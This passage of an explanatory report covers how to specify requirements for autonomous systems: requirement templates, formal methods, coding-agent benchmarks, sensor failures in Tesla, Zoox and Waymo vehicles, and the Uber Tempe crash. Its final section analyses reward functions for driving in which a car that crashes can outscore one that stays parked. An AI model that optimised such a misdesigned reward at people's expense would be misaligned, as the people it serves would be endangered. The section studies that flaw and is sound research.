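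NASA's requirements tool, FRET, is meant to combine the two. Engineers fill in a template, and the tool translates it into temporal logic. According to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), each sentence must name a component and a response, but the condition and the timing are optional, so an engineer can leave out the deadline. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes an added field for probability, which is needed to specify a detection rate.

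In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) tried the tool on a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 prose requirements from a study of the robot's hazards and ended with 117 distinct template sentences. Some of the originals contained several obligations, and others specified the same behaviour. A requirement to "respond appropriately" when a garment will not move became two requirements, one to pause the task at once and another to notify the user and ask for input before continuing. "Timely" became 5 ticks of the system's clock in one place and 30 seconds in another. The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot, which seems a small effort for a machine that physically handles people.

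Their example also shows that a precise requirement can still be a bad one. The prose version required the robot to detect possible collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy", and the template sentence requires a probability of at least 0.9. This would allow the robot to miss one possible collision in ten. The figure came from the expert's experience of laboratory experiments, and users might not accept it, but they can dispute a number more easily than the word "high".

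The wider evidence on templates is favourable but thin. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies of templates and similar restricted languages. Most of the proposed methods had no supporting software, most had either no validation or only a small demonstration, and few had users. The review also describes an earlier study with 107 participants, in which a catalogue of templates made requirements clearer, more complete and easier to verify without adding to the time needed to gather them. That study covered requirements for qualities such as speed and reliability, not for what a system does.

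### Why formal specification is still uncommon

Sogokon and colleagues report that industry still relies mainly on carefully worded prose and keeps formal specification for systems whose failure would have very serious consequences. Formal specification has succeeded for a driverless airport shuttle, among other systems. But engineers find the notation counterintuitive, and simple requirements can turn into unwieldy formulas. A well-known example is the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between someone calling it there and its doors opening. The prose that engineers would have to formalise is often badly written or missing. It can also be very long, as with Britain's rules for aircraft, which run to about 15,000 words. A project to check a drone against those rules formalised three short passages.

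People may also not understand formal specifications once they have them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formal specifications for a team in a simple game of capture the flag and asked whether every plan that obeyed each specification would win. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications did guarantee a win, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Participants were especially poor at noticing when a specification allowed their team to lose, and missing such a flaw is the most serious mistake in a safety review. Those familiar with formal methods did a little better but tended to be overconfident.

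Translating the formulas into indented English made no significant difference. This is a concern for templates too, although the English in the experiment closely followed the structure of the formulas, and a FRET sentence is usually much simpler. The experiment suggests that a procurer should show users scenarios rather than treat their signatures on a formal specification as evidence of agreement.

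Formal methods are harder to apply to autonomous systems. A proof applies to a model of the robot and its surroundings, and nobody can write down everything that might happen on a street. Model checking also becomes harder as the number of possible situations grows. And it is hard to say formally what a neural network should do. A rule like "raise the alarm after a failed check" is easy to write in logic, but no one has a formula that identifies a person from pixel values. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) found 181 relevant papers from 2007 to 2024, and only 31 of them applied formal methods to a component of this kind, mostly machine learning.

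For most procurers, it seems a sensible compromise to use templates for every requirement and add formal logic for the few whose violation could kill someone. Whichever notation they choose, they will still need a measured error rate for any detector trained to recognise people.

### What unclear requirements cost

Researchers can measure the effect of a poor specification by giving the same job to many coding agents, AI programs that write software with little supervision, under different conditions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real commissions on the freelance platform Upwork. Given only the client's initial request and the project files, the model GPT-5.6 Luna produced software that passed all the acceptance tests in 6% of tasks. This rose to 49% when it could first question a simulated client, and to 75% when it had the complete requirements from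 the start. The best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions, which was lower than the weaker Luna's score with complete requirements.

The 6% figure probably exaggerates the problem, since the missing information included details like how to start the program, which no one could guess. However, the simulated client knew the complete requirements and answered patiently, which real clients often do not do. Even when the client had fully disclosed a missing requirement, the agent still explained it wrongly afterwards in 3 to 6% of cases.

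Careful authors leave gaps too. *TestJack* (2026) examined 113 programming tasks whose authors had written and reviewed the instructions themselves, and classified 29 as underspecified. It counted a task as underspecified when the instructions did not state a requirement and most of the models that otherwise passed had skipped it.

Some gaps in a specification come from ambiguous grammar. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) lists three kinds of ambiguity that earlier research found most damaging. In the warehouse, "report guards and visitors without passes" doesn't make clear whether "without passes" applies to the guards too (coordination). Told to "scan the tag on the box and move it", the robot might move either the tag or the box (reference). In "confront the person with the scanner", either the robot or the person could be holding the scanner (attachment).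 The paper also reports that language models are unreliable at spotting ambiguous requirements, so a procurer shouldn't leave the review to a model.

### Twenty-seven programmers and forty-eight agents

A procurer can have several developers build the same system separately and use the majority output, which works well against these problems if the versions fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently by having 27 students each write a program to decide, from a set of radar points, whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

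In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification, with 15 worked examples, to 23 models running in five agent systems, and asked each for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a screening of 200 test cases. They then ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a reference program.

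If version *i* fails on a fraction *p<sub>i</sub>* of the inputs, and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is *P*<sub>0</sub> = ∏(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*). The chance that exactly one fails is

*P*<sub>1</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>* ∏<sub>*j*≠*i*</sub>(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*),

and the expected number of joint failures in a million inputs is 1,000,000 × (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>). This came to about 115. The researchers counted 429, a gap of 29 standard deviations. Changing the programming language did not remove the problem: many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

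Most of the shared failures came from two of the specification's 15 geometric conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points form an obtuse triangle, the smallest containing circle is smaller than the one through all three points. Two other conditions were truly ambiguous, because the specification leaves open which of two ways to measure an angle. Both ways give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but not under the approximate comparison the programs had to use.

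Ron and colleagues go further than their analysis supports when they conclude that most of the errors came from weaknesses in the specification. The circle conditions were hard but clear, and the agents got the geometry wrong. Still, a worked example with an obtuse triangle would probably have prevented the mistake, and the procurer is usually the party who can supply one.

Voting reduced the average number of failed inputs from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. One very bad program accounts for more than half of the individual failures, so part of the gain comes from outvoting it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members made the same mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 224 other problems. Groups of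 three or five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and under 30% when one model had written all the programs.

Extra versions may be more useful for checking the specification than for running the system. A procurer can have several agents implement a draft cheaply, run the versions on the same inputs and look at where their outputs differ. Some differences will come from ordinary bugs, but others will come from sentences in the draft that need rewriting. The method will miss any mistake that all the versions share.

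### Judging a draft requirement

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for Britain's defence research laboratory, list a dozen qualities of a good requirement and discuss which of them machine learning makes harder to achieve. No test can show that a learned component will always succeed, so they recommend stating an acceptable threshold. They also want to be able to trace each requirement back to a need and forward to particular tests, although with a neural network the trail may lead only to the network as a whole. Together with Grimm and colleagues' method, this suggests four checks for each sentence in a draft:

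- It is measurable. "Promptly", "regularly" and "high accuracy" have become numbers with units, and any detection rate has a limit on false alarms beside it.
- It is bounded. The draft states the building sizes, lighting, postures and equipment for which the numbers hold, and what the system should do outside those limits.
- A named party owns it. The procurer answers for the need, the figure and the assumptions, and the developer answers for the sensor or rule that stands for each term and for disclosing its known failures. Nobody changes 80% to 70% without the owner's agreement.
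- It is linked to a test that the system could fail. If nobody can describe such a test, the procurer should rewrite the sentence before asking anyone to build from it.

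## Checking that the sensors can detect what the requirements name

The requirements for a patrol robot or a car refer to people, passes, trucks and smoke, but sensors measure light, heat, distance and radio signals. Once the developer has chosen a measurement to represent each thing the requirements refer to, the procurer needs to know how often it will be wrong and in what conditions it stops working.

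### From light to a label

The earlier request was for a system that finds people in red shirts. In such a system, light from a lamp reflects off the shirt into a camera, which records three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Software picks out the pixels whose numbers fall within a range the developer defined as "red", groups neighbouring ones into a blob, and compares the blob's outline with a person's. If the outlines match well enough, the software outputs the label "person in a red shirt".

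The numbers depend on the lamp as well as the cloth. In a simplified model, each number is the lamp's brightness in that colour multiplied by the share of it that the cloth reflects. Suppose red cloth reflects 90% of red light and 9% of green and blue, while white cloth reflects 90% of everything:

| Shirt | Lamp (red, green, blue) | Camera reading |
|---|---|---|
| Red | White (100, 100, 100) | 90, 9, 9 |
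| White | Red (100, 10, 10) | 90, 9, 9 |
| Red | Blue (10, 10, 100) | 9, 0.9, 9 |

The first two readings are identical, so no definition of "red" can separate a red shirt under a white lamp from a white shirt under a red one. Under the blue lamp, the camera receives no more red than blue from the red shirt, and the software will miss it. A person in the room would usually do better, because people notice the colour of the lamp and allow for it.

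Readings also vary slightly from one moment to the next, which engineers call measurement error. Smart and colleagues point out that the robot classifies a colour just outside the defined range as "not red", just as it does blue. If the range starts at 85 and readings vary by 3 either way, the software will keep finding and losing a shirt that reads 86. Averaging several images usually solves this, but it doesn't correct for the lamp, which shifts every reading in the same direction.

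The property a sensor measures also may not always accompany the object it is meant to detect. Face-detection software looks for groups of pixel values that usually accompany a face, so it often responds to posters and whiteboard sketches. Smart and colleagues imagine a robot that patrols an art museum at night and photographs anyone it encounters. It might return with many pictures of the portraits. A system can also miss an object that lacks the expected property. For example, a cruise control that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead can fail if that vehicle is too tall or has a long, thin object sticking out of the back.

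Some conditions make sensors unreliable. Rain and snow can make some sensors nearly useless, and lasers have trouble with glass and table legs. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) describes a ten-year-old boy in New York who unlocked his mother's iPhone with his own face, but only under certain lighting in one of the family's bedrooms. A demonstration in another room might not have revealed the problem.

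### A pass reader that misses one pass in fifty

The warehouse robot recognises the guard by a radio tag in the guard's pass. Suppose its tag reader misses 2% of valid passes, and the robot meets the guard once per patrol. It will raise a false alarm about once every 50 patrols. If the specification allows only one false alarm per 100 patrols, the robot does not meet it, even though the tag reader detects 98% of valid passes.

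An obvious remedy is to read the pass twice and raise the alarm only if both attempts fail. The chance of a false alarm per patrol is then

0.02 × *r*,

where *r* is the chance that the second read fails when the first one has. If the two reads are independent, *r* is also 0.02, and the result is 0.0004, or one false alarm in 2,500 patrols. But if the tag is broken or the guard keeps it in a metal case, the second read will fail for the same reason as the first. If every miss is of this sort, *r* is 1 and the robot is back to one false alarm in 50.

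To meet the limit of one in 100, *r* must be 0.5 or less. The developer can measure *r* by recording the result of the second attempt after each failed read. Asking the guard to hold up the pass before trying again will probably reduce *r* more than retrying immediately.

The calculation also assumes a single meeting. If the robot loses track of the guard and checks the pass at three separate meetings, with one read each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9% (one in 17 patrols). Poor tracking can therefore cancel the benefit of a good reader.

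Extra reads also give an intruder more chances to pass. Suppose a single read wrongly accepts an intruder 1% of the time, perhaps because it picks up a nearby guard's tag. If the system accepts anyone who passes either of two independent reads, it will wrongly accept an intruder almost 2% of the time. The procurer should therefore set limits on both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections before the developer starts adjusting the reader.

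### The white trailer

Joshua Brown died in 2016 when his Tesla drove under the side of a truck's trailer as the truck turned across a Florida highway. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. The car also had radar, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that it filtered out anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid braking for no reason.

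Smart and colleagues' description of a truck mistaken for a cloud relies on a newspaper article. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found instead in 2017 that Tesla had not designed the car's systems to identify a truck crossing its path. If so, a camera that could tell trailers from clouds might not have saved Brown. The larger problem was that drivers could use the system on roads with crossing traffic, which it was not designed to handle.

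Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, notes that a Tesla Model 3 repeated the sequence in 2019, which suggests that the company had not solved the problem by then. Better sensors alone would not have prevented every fatal crash of the period. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had detected her several seconds before hitting her but mishandled the detection.

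### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

The most important current case is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. It also introduced software meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and alert the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) reports nine, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which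 FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began to develop an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a new way of processing camera signals that it says eliminates the problem with glare, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

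These findings are preliminary and do not show that FSD is more dangerous in fog than an unaided driver. Nine crashes are very few for a system available in millions of cars, and people crash in fog and glare too, but limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The system's late warnings are stronger evidence against it, because a supervising driver has to know when to take over, and the warnings came too late to be useful in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.

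NHTSA upgraded the case to an "engineering analysis", a more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to a copy of the opening document (NHTSA, 2026). In July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. By early December there had been no news of a recall or of the case being closed.

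NHTSA's questions would be a good model for any buyer. The agency asks for the distances at which the system can detect an object and classify it in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It asks which poor conditions the system cannot recognise, how many seconds the system takes to recognise an obscurity that comes into view, and how many more pass before the driver gets an alert. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone, though the title by itself is weak evidence of those limits.

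### A robotaxi in smoke

A recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, involved a similar problem in a car with no driver to alert. On 20 June 2026 one of its empty vehicles drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones around it. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it backwards, and emergency crews then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

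Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records no injuries and no similar event. The company first strengthened its measures for keeping the cars away from active fires, then released new software on 15 July. A week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

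Zoox left the form's "cause" field blank, so outsiders can't tell whether the sensors gave a poor signal in smoke or detected the smoke well enough but the software had no category for it. These two problems would need different fixes. The mention of missing cones suggests that the car normally relies on cones to recognise a closed scene, but the first vehicles to reach a fire may arrive before anyone has set out cones.

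Two recalls by the robotaxi company Waymo show why it is important to distinguish failures of detection from failures of response. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars could slow down but fail to stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a fast road. A better water sensor would not have helped, because the error was in the response. In another recall, over cars that entered freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports 3,871 recalled vehicles and describes six events in April in which cars failed to recognise that a ramp was closed.

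### Using human sight as the standard

Specifying how well a camera system should perform is hard, because recognising every pedestrian is unrealistic and a figure such as 95% means little unless somebody specifies the images. One line of research uses people as the reference, so the system's answer should stay the same under any change to an image that would not affect a person's answer.

Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned this into a procedure. They took ordinary photographs and altered them by small steps, for instance by blurring or darkening them. They then asked about 2,000 people to identify what the pictures contained, and used the answers to estimate how large a change people could tolerate before their accuracy fell. If *t* is that limit, the requirement for the machine is roughly

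accuracy(*s*) ≥ accuracy(0) for every change of size *s* ≤ *t*.

A second version requires the machine to keep giving the same answer within the limit, whether or not its original answer was right, so it can be checked on unlabelled images. The team applied the requirements to 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had missed. In 2024, a group that included some of the same researchers ran a larger study with more than 7,000 participants. They concluded that the gap between people and machines was wider than earlier tests had indicated, though current models may well have narrowed it.

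The approach could also help in judging more recent results, such as the fall in model confidence that the 2026 road-sign study recorded as a stop sign got closer. A person who has recognised a sign from a distance rarely becomes less sure of it when nearer. Under a human-based requirement, that fall would be a reason to investigate, even if the models still gave the right label.

The main advantage of using human sight as the standard is that drivers can more easily anticipate the machine's failures. They expect trouble in thick fog because they can't see well themselves, so they may be ready to take over. They are much less prepared for a system that loses track of a car they can see plainly. But human sight is a poor standard for tasks people do badly, such as seeing an unlit pedestrian at night, where an infrared camera should do better. Classifying a photograph is also much simpler than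 driving, so passing a photograph-classification test would be only a minimum requirement.

For a warehouse, Smart and colleagues suggest a more direct comparison. The robot follows a human guard for a few nights and records its sensor data, while the guard presses a button when they see someone suspicious. The developer can then check whether the software picks out the same people. This measures agreement with one guard, including their mistakes, but it uses the real building and the robot's own sensors.

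### What each party has to state

Besides naming a sensor for each term, the developer has to say how accurate the result is likely to be, according to Smart and colleagues. The procurer has to describe the conditions in which the sensors must work, such as moonlight or indoor lighting, and whether people will be alone or in groups. For the patrol robot, the developer's disclosure might begin like this:

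| Term and measurement | Likely to miss | Likely to mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Person: warm shape in an infrared camera | Someone behind a shelf, or in a room close to skin temperature | A machine that is still warm |
| Equipment: obstacle in a knee-height laser scan | Glass, thin table legs, anything that overhangs | A person standing still |
| Pass: radio tag within ten feet | A broken tag, or one behind metal | A stolen pass, or one carried by somebody nearby |

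The procurer can then compare each entry with the building. If the warehouse has a glass partition, the second row becomes urgent. The procurer should also state the lighting (in numbers where possible), the temperature range, and any dust or steam. Some conditions are easier to define by their effect. NHTSA's questions to Tesla cover airborne matter or light that the vehicle "cannot clear" and that stops it from classifying objects properly. This excludes darkness that headlights can deal with. The definition suits an investigation, but a developer would also need a measurable limit to test against, such as visibility in metres.

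If the developer discloses a limit and the procurer deploys the system outside it anyway, the procurer is largely responsible. If the procurer never mentions steam, the developer has a partial excuse, although a developer who knows that steam blinds the camera should ask. Tesla and Zoox are each both developer and procurer, so a regulator may have to demand the disclosure after a crash, as NHTSA has done.

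### Comparing the fixes

Adding a second kind of sensor is most useful when the two fail for different reasons. Fog that hides a car from a camera usually has much less effect on radar. In the pass-reader calculation, a different kind of sensor lowers *r*, while a second identical camera behind the same windscreen may hardly change it. Banerjee and Chanda recommend cross-checking several sources, and cite the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic system pushed the nose down based on readings from one sensor. They suspect that a requirement to use several sensors never reached the software team.

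Adding sensors also means deciding what the car should do when they disagree. If either of two sensors can trigger the brakes, the car will miss fewer obstacles but brake more often for nothing. Requiring both to agree reduces needless braking but makes the car miss more obstacles. The radar in Brown's car didn't help because Tesla had chosen to filter out some of what it detected.

Narrowing the operating conditions is usually the quickest fix, though it makes the service less useful. Companies often do it while they work on another fix. After the flooded-road incident, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps (The Next Web, 2026). More recently, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways after they had entered closed lanes 11 times.

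The limit can be on speed instead of place. A car travelling at speed *v*, which takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at a rate *a*, needs a distance of

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

to stop. Assume that it reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is realistic on a dry road. At 108 km/h it needs about 94 metres. If fog reduces the distance at which it can detect a stationary car to 50 metres, it should not exceed about 73 km/h. If the system first has to alert a person, and three seconds pass before that person brakes, the limit falls to about 46 km/h. A requirement to "slow down in fog" should therefore come with a detection distance and a reaction time.

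A car can't slow down for fog it hasn't recognised, so applying such limits automatically requires a monitor that detects degraded sensing. But the monitor will have its own misses and false alarms, and if it depends on the same camera as the driving system, the glare that hides a truck may also affect the monitor. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monitors' error counts and asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Developers have a motive to make such alerts less intrusive, because drivers dislike constant interruptions. The specification should state how many poor-visibility events the monitor may miss, how early it must respond, and what the vehicle does if nobody takes over.

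Changing the site is often the cheapest option when the buyer controls it. The museum could mark its portraits on the robot's map, and the warehouse could put tape across its glass partition at the height of the laser. This is rarely possible on public roads, and somebody may remove the warehouse's tape a year later without knowing what it was for. The specification should record the change as an assumption and name the person who checks that it is still in place.

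## Turning human goals into machine objectives

Even when a machine has a perfect sensor, somebody has to specify what it should do about the things it detects. They have to turn a goal like "drive safely" or "treat the infection" into something a computer can execute, which may be a set of rules, a threshold, or a score that a learning program is designed to raise. The result usually omits parts of the goal.

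Some requirements are left out because nobody thinks to state them. A human driver, for example, doesn't need to be told that people sometimes cross the road in the wrong place. Others are lost when a developer replaces a goal that is hard to measure, such as getting passengers where they want to go, with an easier one, such as the share of the route covered. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that a taxi service that always drops people halfway would do as well on that measure as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest.

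Goals also conflict. A car that brakes for every doubtful object is more likely to be hit from behind, but one that waits until it is certain may hit somebody. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each risk. If the weights are wrong, a machine can behave dangerously even when all its goals are sensible.

### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the difference between what people intend and what the specification states the "semantic gap". It arises because people's intentions are implicit and ambiguous, and cover more than any explicit specification. Every autonomous system probably has such a gap, including systems that never hurt anyone. A translation failure, by contrast, is a particular mistake that someone makes when turning intentions into a specification.

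In their account, the gap has three sources. The first is the surroundings, since nobody can list everything that may happen on a city street, and the street keeps changing. The second is the system itself, which is complicated, has only a limited grasp of its environment and may change with use. The third is the transfer of decisions from people to machines, because people doing the job supply judgement that nobody wrote down. For instance, drivers cross a solid line to get round an obstacle, although traffic law may forbid it. A car that keeps strictly to the rule may surprise the drivers behind it, and one of them may run into it.

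Their medical example is AI Clinician, a program that advises doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 variables from a patient's electronic record to place the patient in one of 750 states. It then recommends one of five dose levels for intravenous fluid and one of five for drugs that raise blood pressure. The doctors' goal is to cure the patient, while the program's objective is to choose actions that will probably move the patient to a state with a higher score.

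The method considers only the patient's present state and ignores how they got there. The record omits fluid that the body loses in ways no device registers. Burton and colleagues warn that the program could therefore suggest more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient is already waterlogged, but they don't report a case of this.

A machine learning program learns from examples and needs no written rules. Somebody still has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention, which is hard if nobody has stated the intention.

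### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the full report of the National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

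| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
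| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each either standing still or heading along the neighbouring lane.

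Uber had also not designed the software to assign a goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and searched for another path. The delay also gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently when it didn't need to.

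The car did not alert the operator when this one-second period began. When the period ended, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

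### Rules that lost the pedestrian

This was mainly a translation failure, although sensing also failed, since the system never identified the pedestrian as a pedestrian. Its sensors had registered something in the road for 5.6 seconds. A driver who sees an object moving steadily towards their lane doesn't need to know whether it is a bicycle or a person before slowing down. The car lacked that response because of how people had written its rules.

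The NTSB gives two somewhat inconsistent explanations for the wrong labels. One passage attributes them to the absence of a crosswalk, and another to the general difficulty of identifying objects. If the first is right, even the mislabelling came partly from a rule.

A rough calculation suggests that the faulty predictions mattered more than the one-second delay. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the woman when it first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on braking and jerk, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash without triggering the delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Braking immediately would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the jerk limit kept the braking force from building up quickly. These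 figures ignore any lag in the brakes.

Uber had ample evidence that people crossed roads in this way. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company also trained operators to deal with jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. One part of Uber was therefore preparing staff for a situation that another part had left out of the software. Because Uber was both developer and procurer, no contract or formal handover required the two parts to share what they knew.

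The NTSB accepts that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to make mistakes. It objects that Uber not only suppressed braking but also ruled out hard braking as a way to make a crash less severe, and switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber switched off the Volvo's system because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands.

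Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With Volvo's own system, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

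After the crash, Uber added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal and kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, raised the jerk limit to 20 and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the pedestrian. It also recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before that moment, so better classification explains part of the improvement.

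The board's formal finding, however, gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. A television show was streaming to her account at the time, and she was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The board found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It traces all three to an inadequate safety culture. Further contributing factors were that the impaired pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk (tests found methamphetamine in her blood) and that the Arizona transport department's oversight of testing was insufficient.

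The two accounts are compatible, because the translation failure explains why the car didn't brake in time and the finding about the operator explains why the safeguard against such failures didn't work either. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so its choice of probable cause doesn't settle who owed what to whom.

### Putting a price on a crash

Uber's engineers wrote many of their car's rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program instead tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible. The program can learn how to drive this way, but the designer has to specify in numbers how bad a crash is compared with being late.

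Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used this method for driving. For nine of them, they could compare the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crashed car the higher total, though one of the seven came from a racing video game, where nobody should expect real-world safety. As the paper describes it, the reward for CARLA, an open driving simulator, gave one point per metre travelled and deducted 0.00002 points for complete collision damage. A car that crashed after 500 metres ended with about 501 points, against 0 for the parked car.

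The other two reward functions ranked the trips correctly, but they still put a low price on crashing. To measure this, one can ask how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying put. Let *G* be the total reward for a trip and *p* the proportion of trips that succeed. The two options score the same when

*G*(parked) = *p* *G*(success) + (1 − *p*) *G*(crash),

which gives

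*p* = (*G*(parked) − *G*(crash)) / (*G*(success) − *G*(crash)).

One of the two came from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. Its designers deducted 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and that a car which never sets off runs into the 20-second time limit:

| Trip | Calculation | Total reward |
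|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 × (−0.01) + 1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway | 10 × (−0.01) − 10 | −10.1 |
| Never sets off | 100 × (−0.01) | −1 |

So *p* = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.83. A car that crashes once for every five successful crossings scores the same as one that never moves, and a slightly better driver scores higher. To turn this into a distance, count the successful trips per crash, add half a trip for the crash itself, and multiply by the length of the route:

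(*p* / (1 − *p*) + 0.5) × 0.02 km ≈ 0.11 km.

Under this reward, driving is worthwhile for any car that goes more than about 110 metres between crashes.

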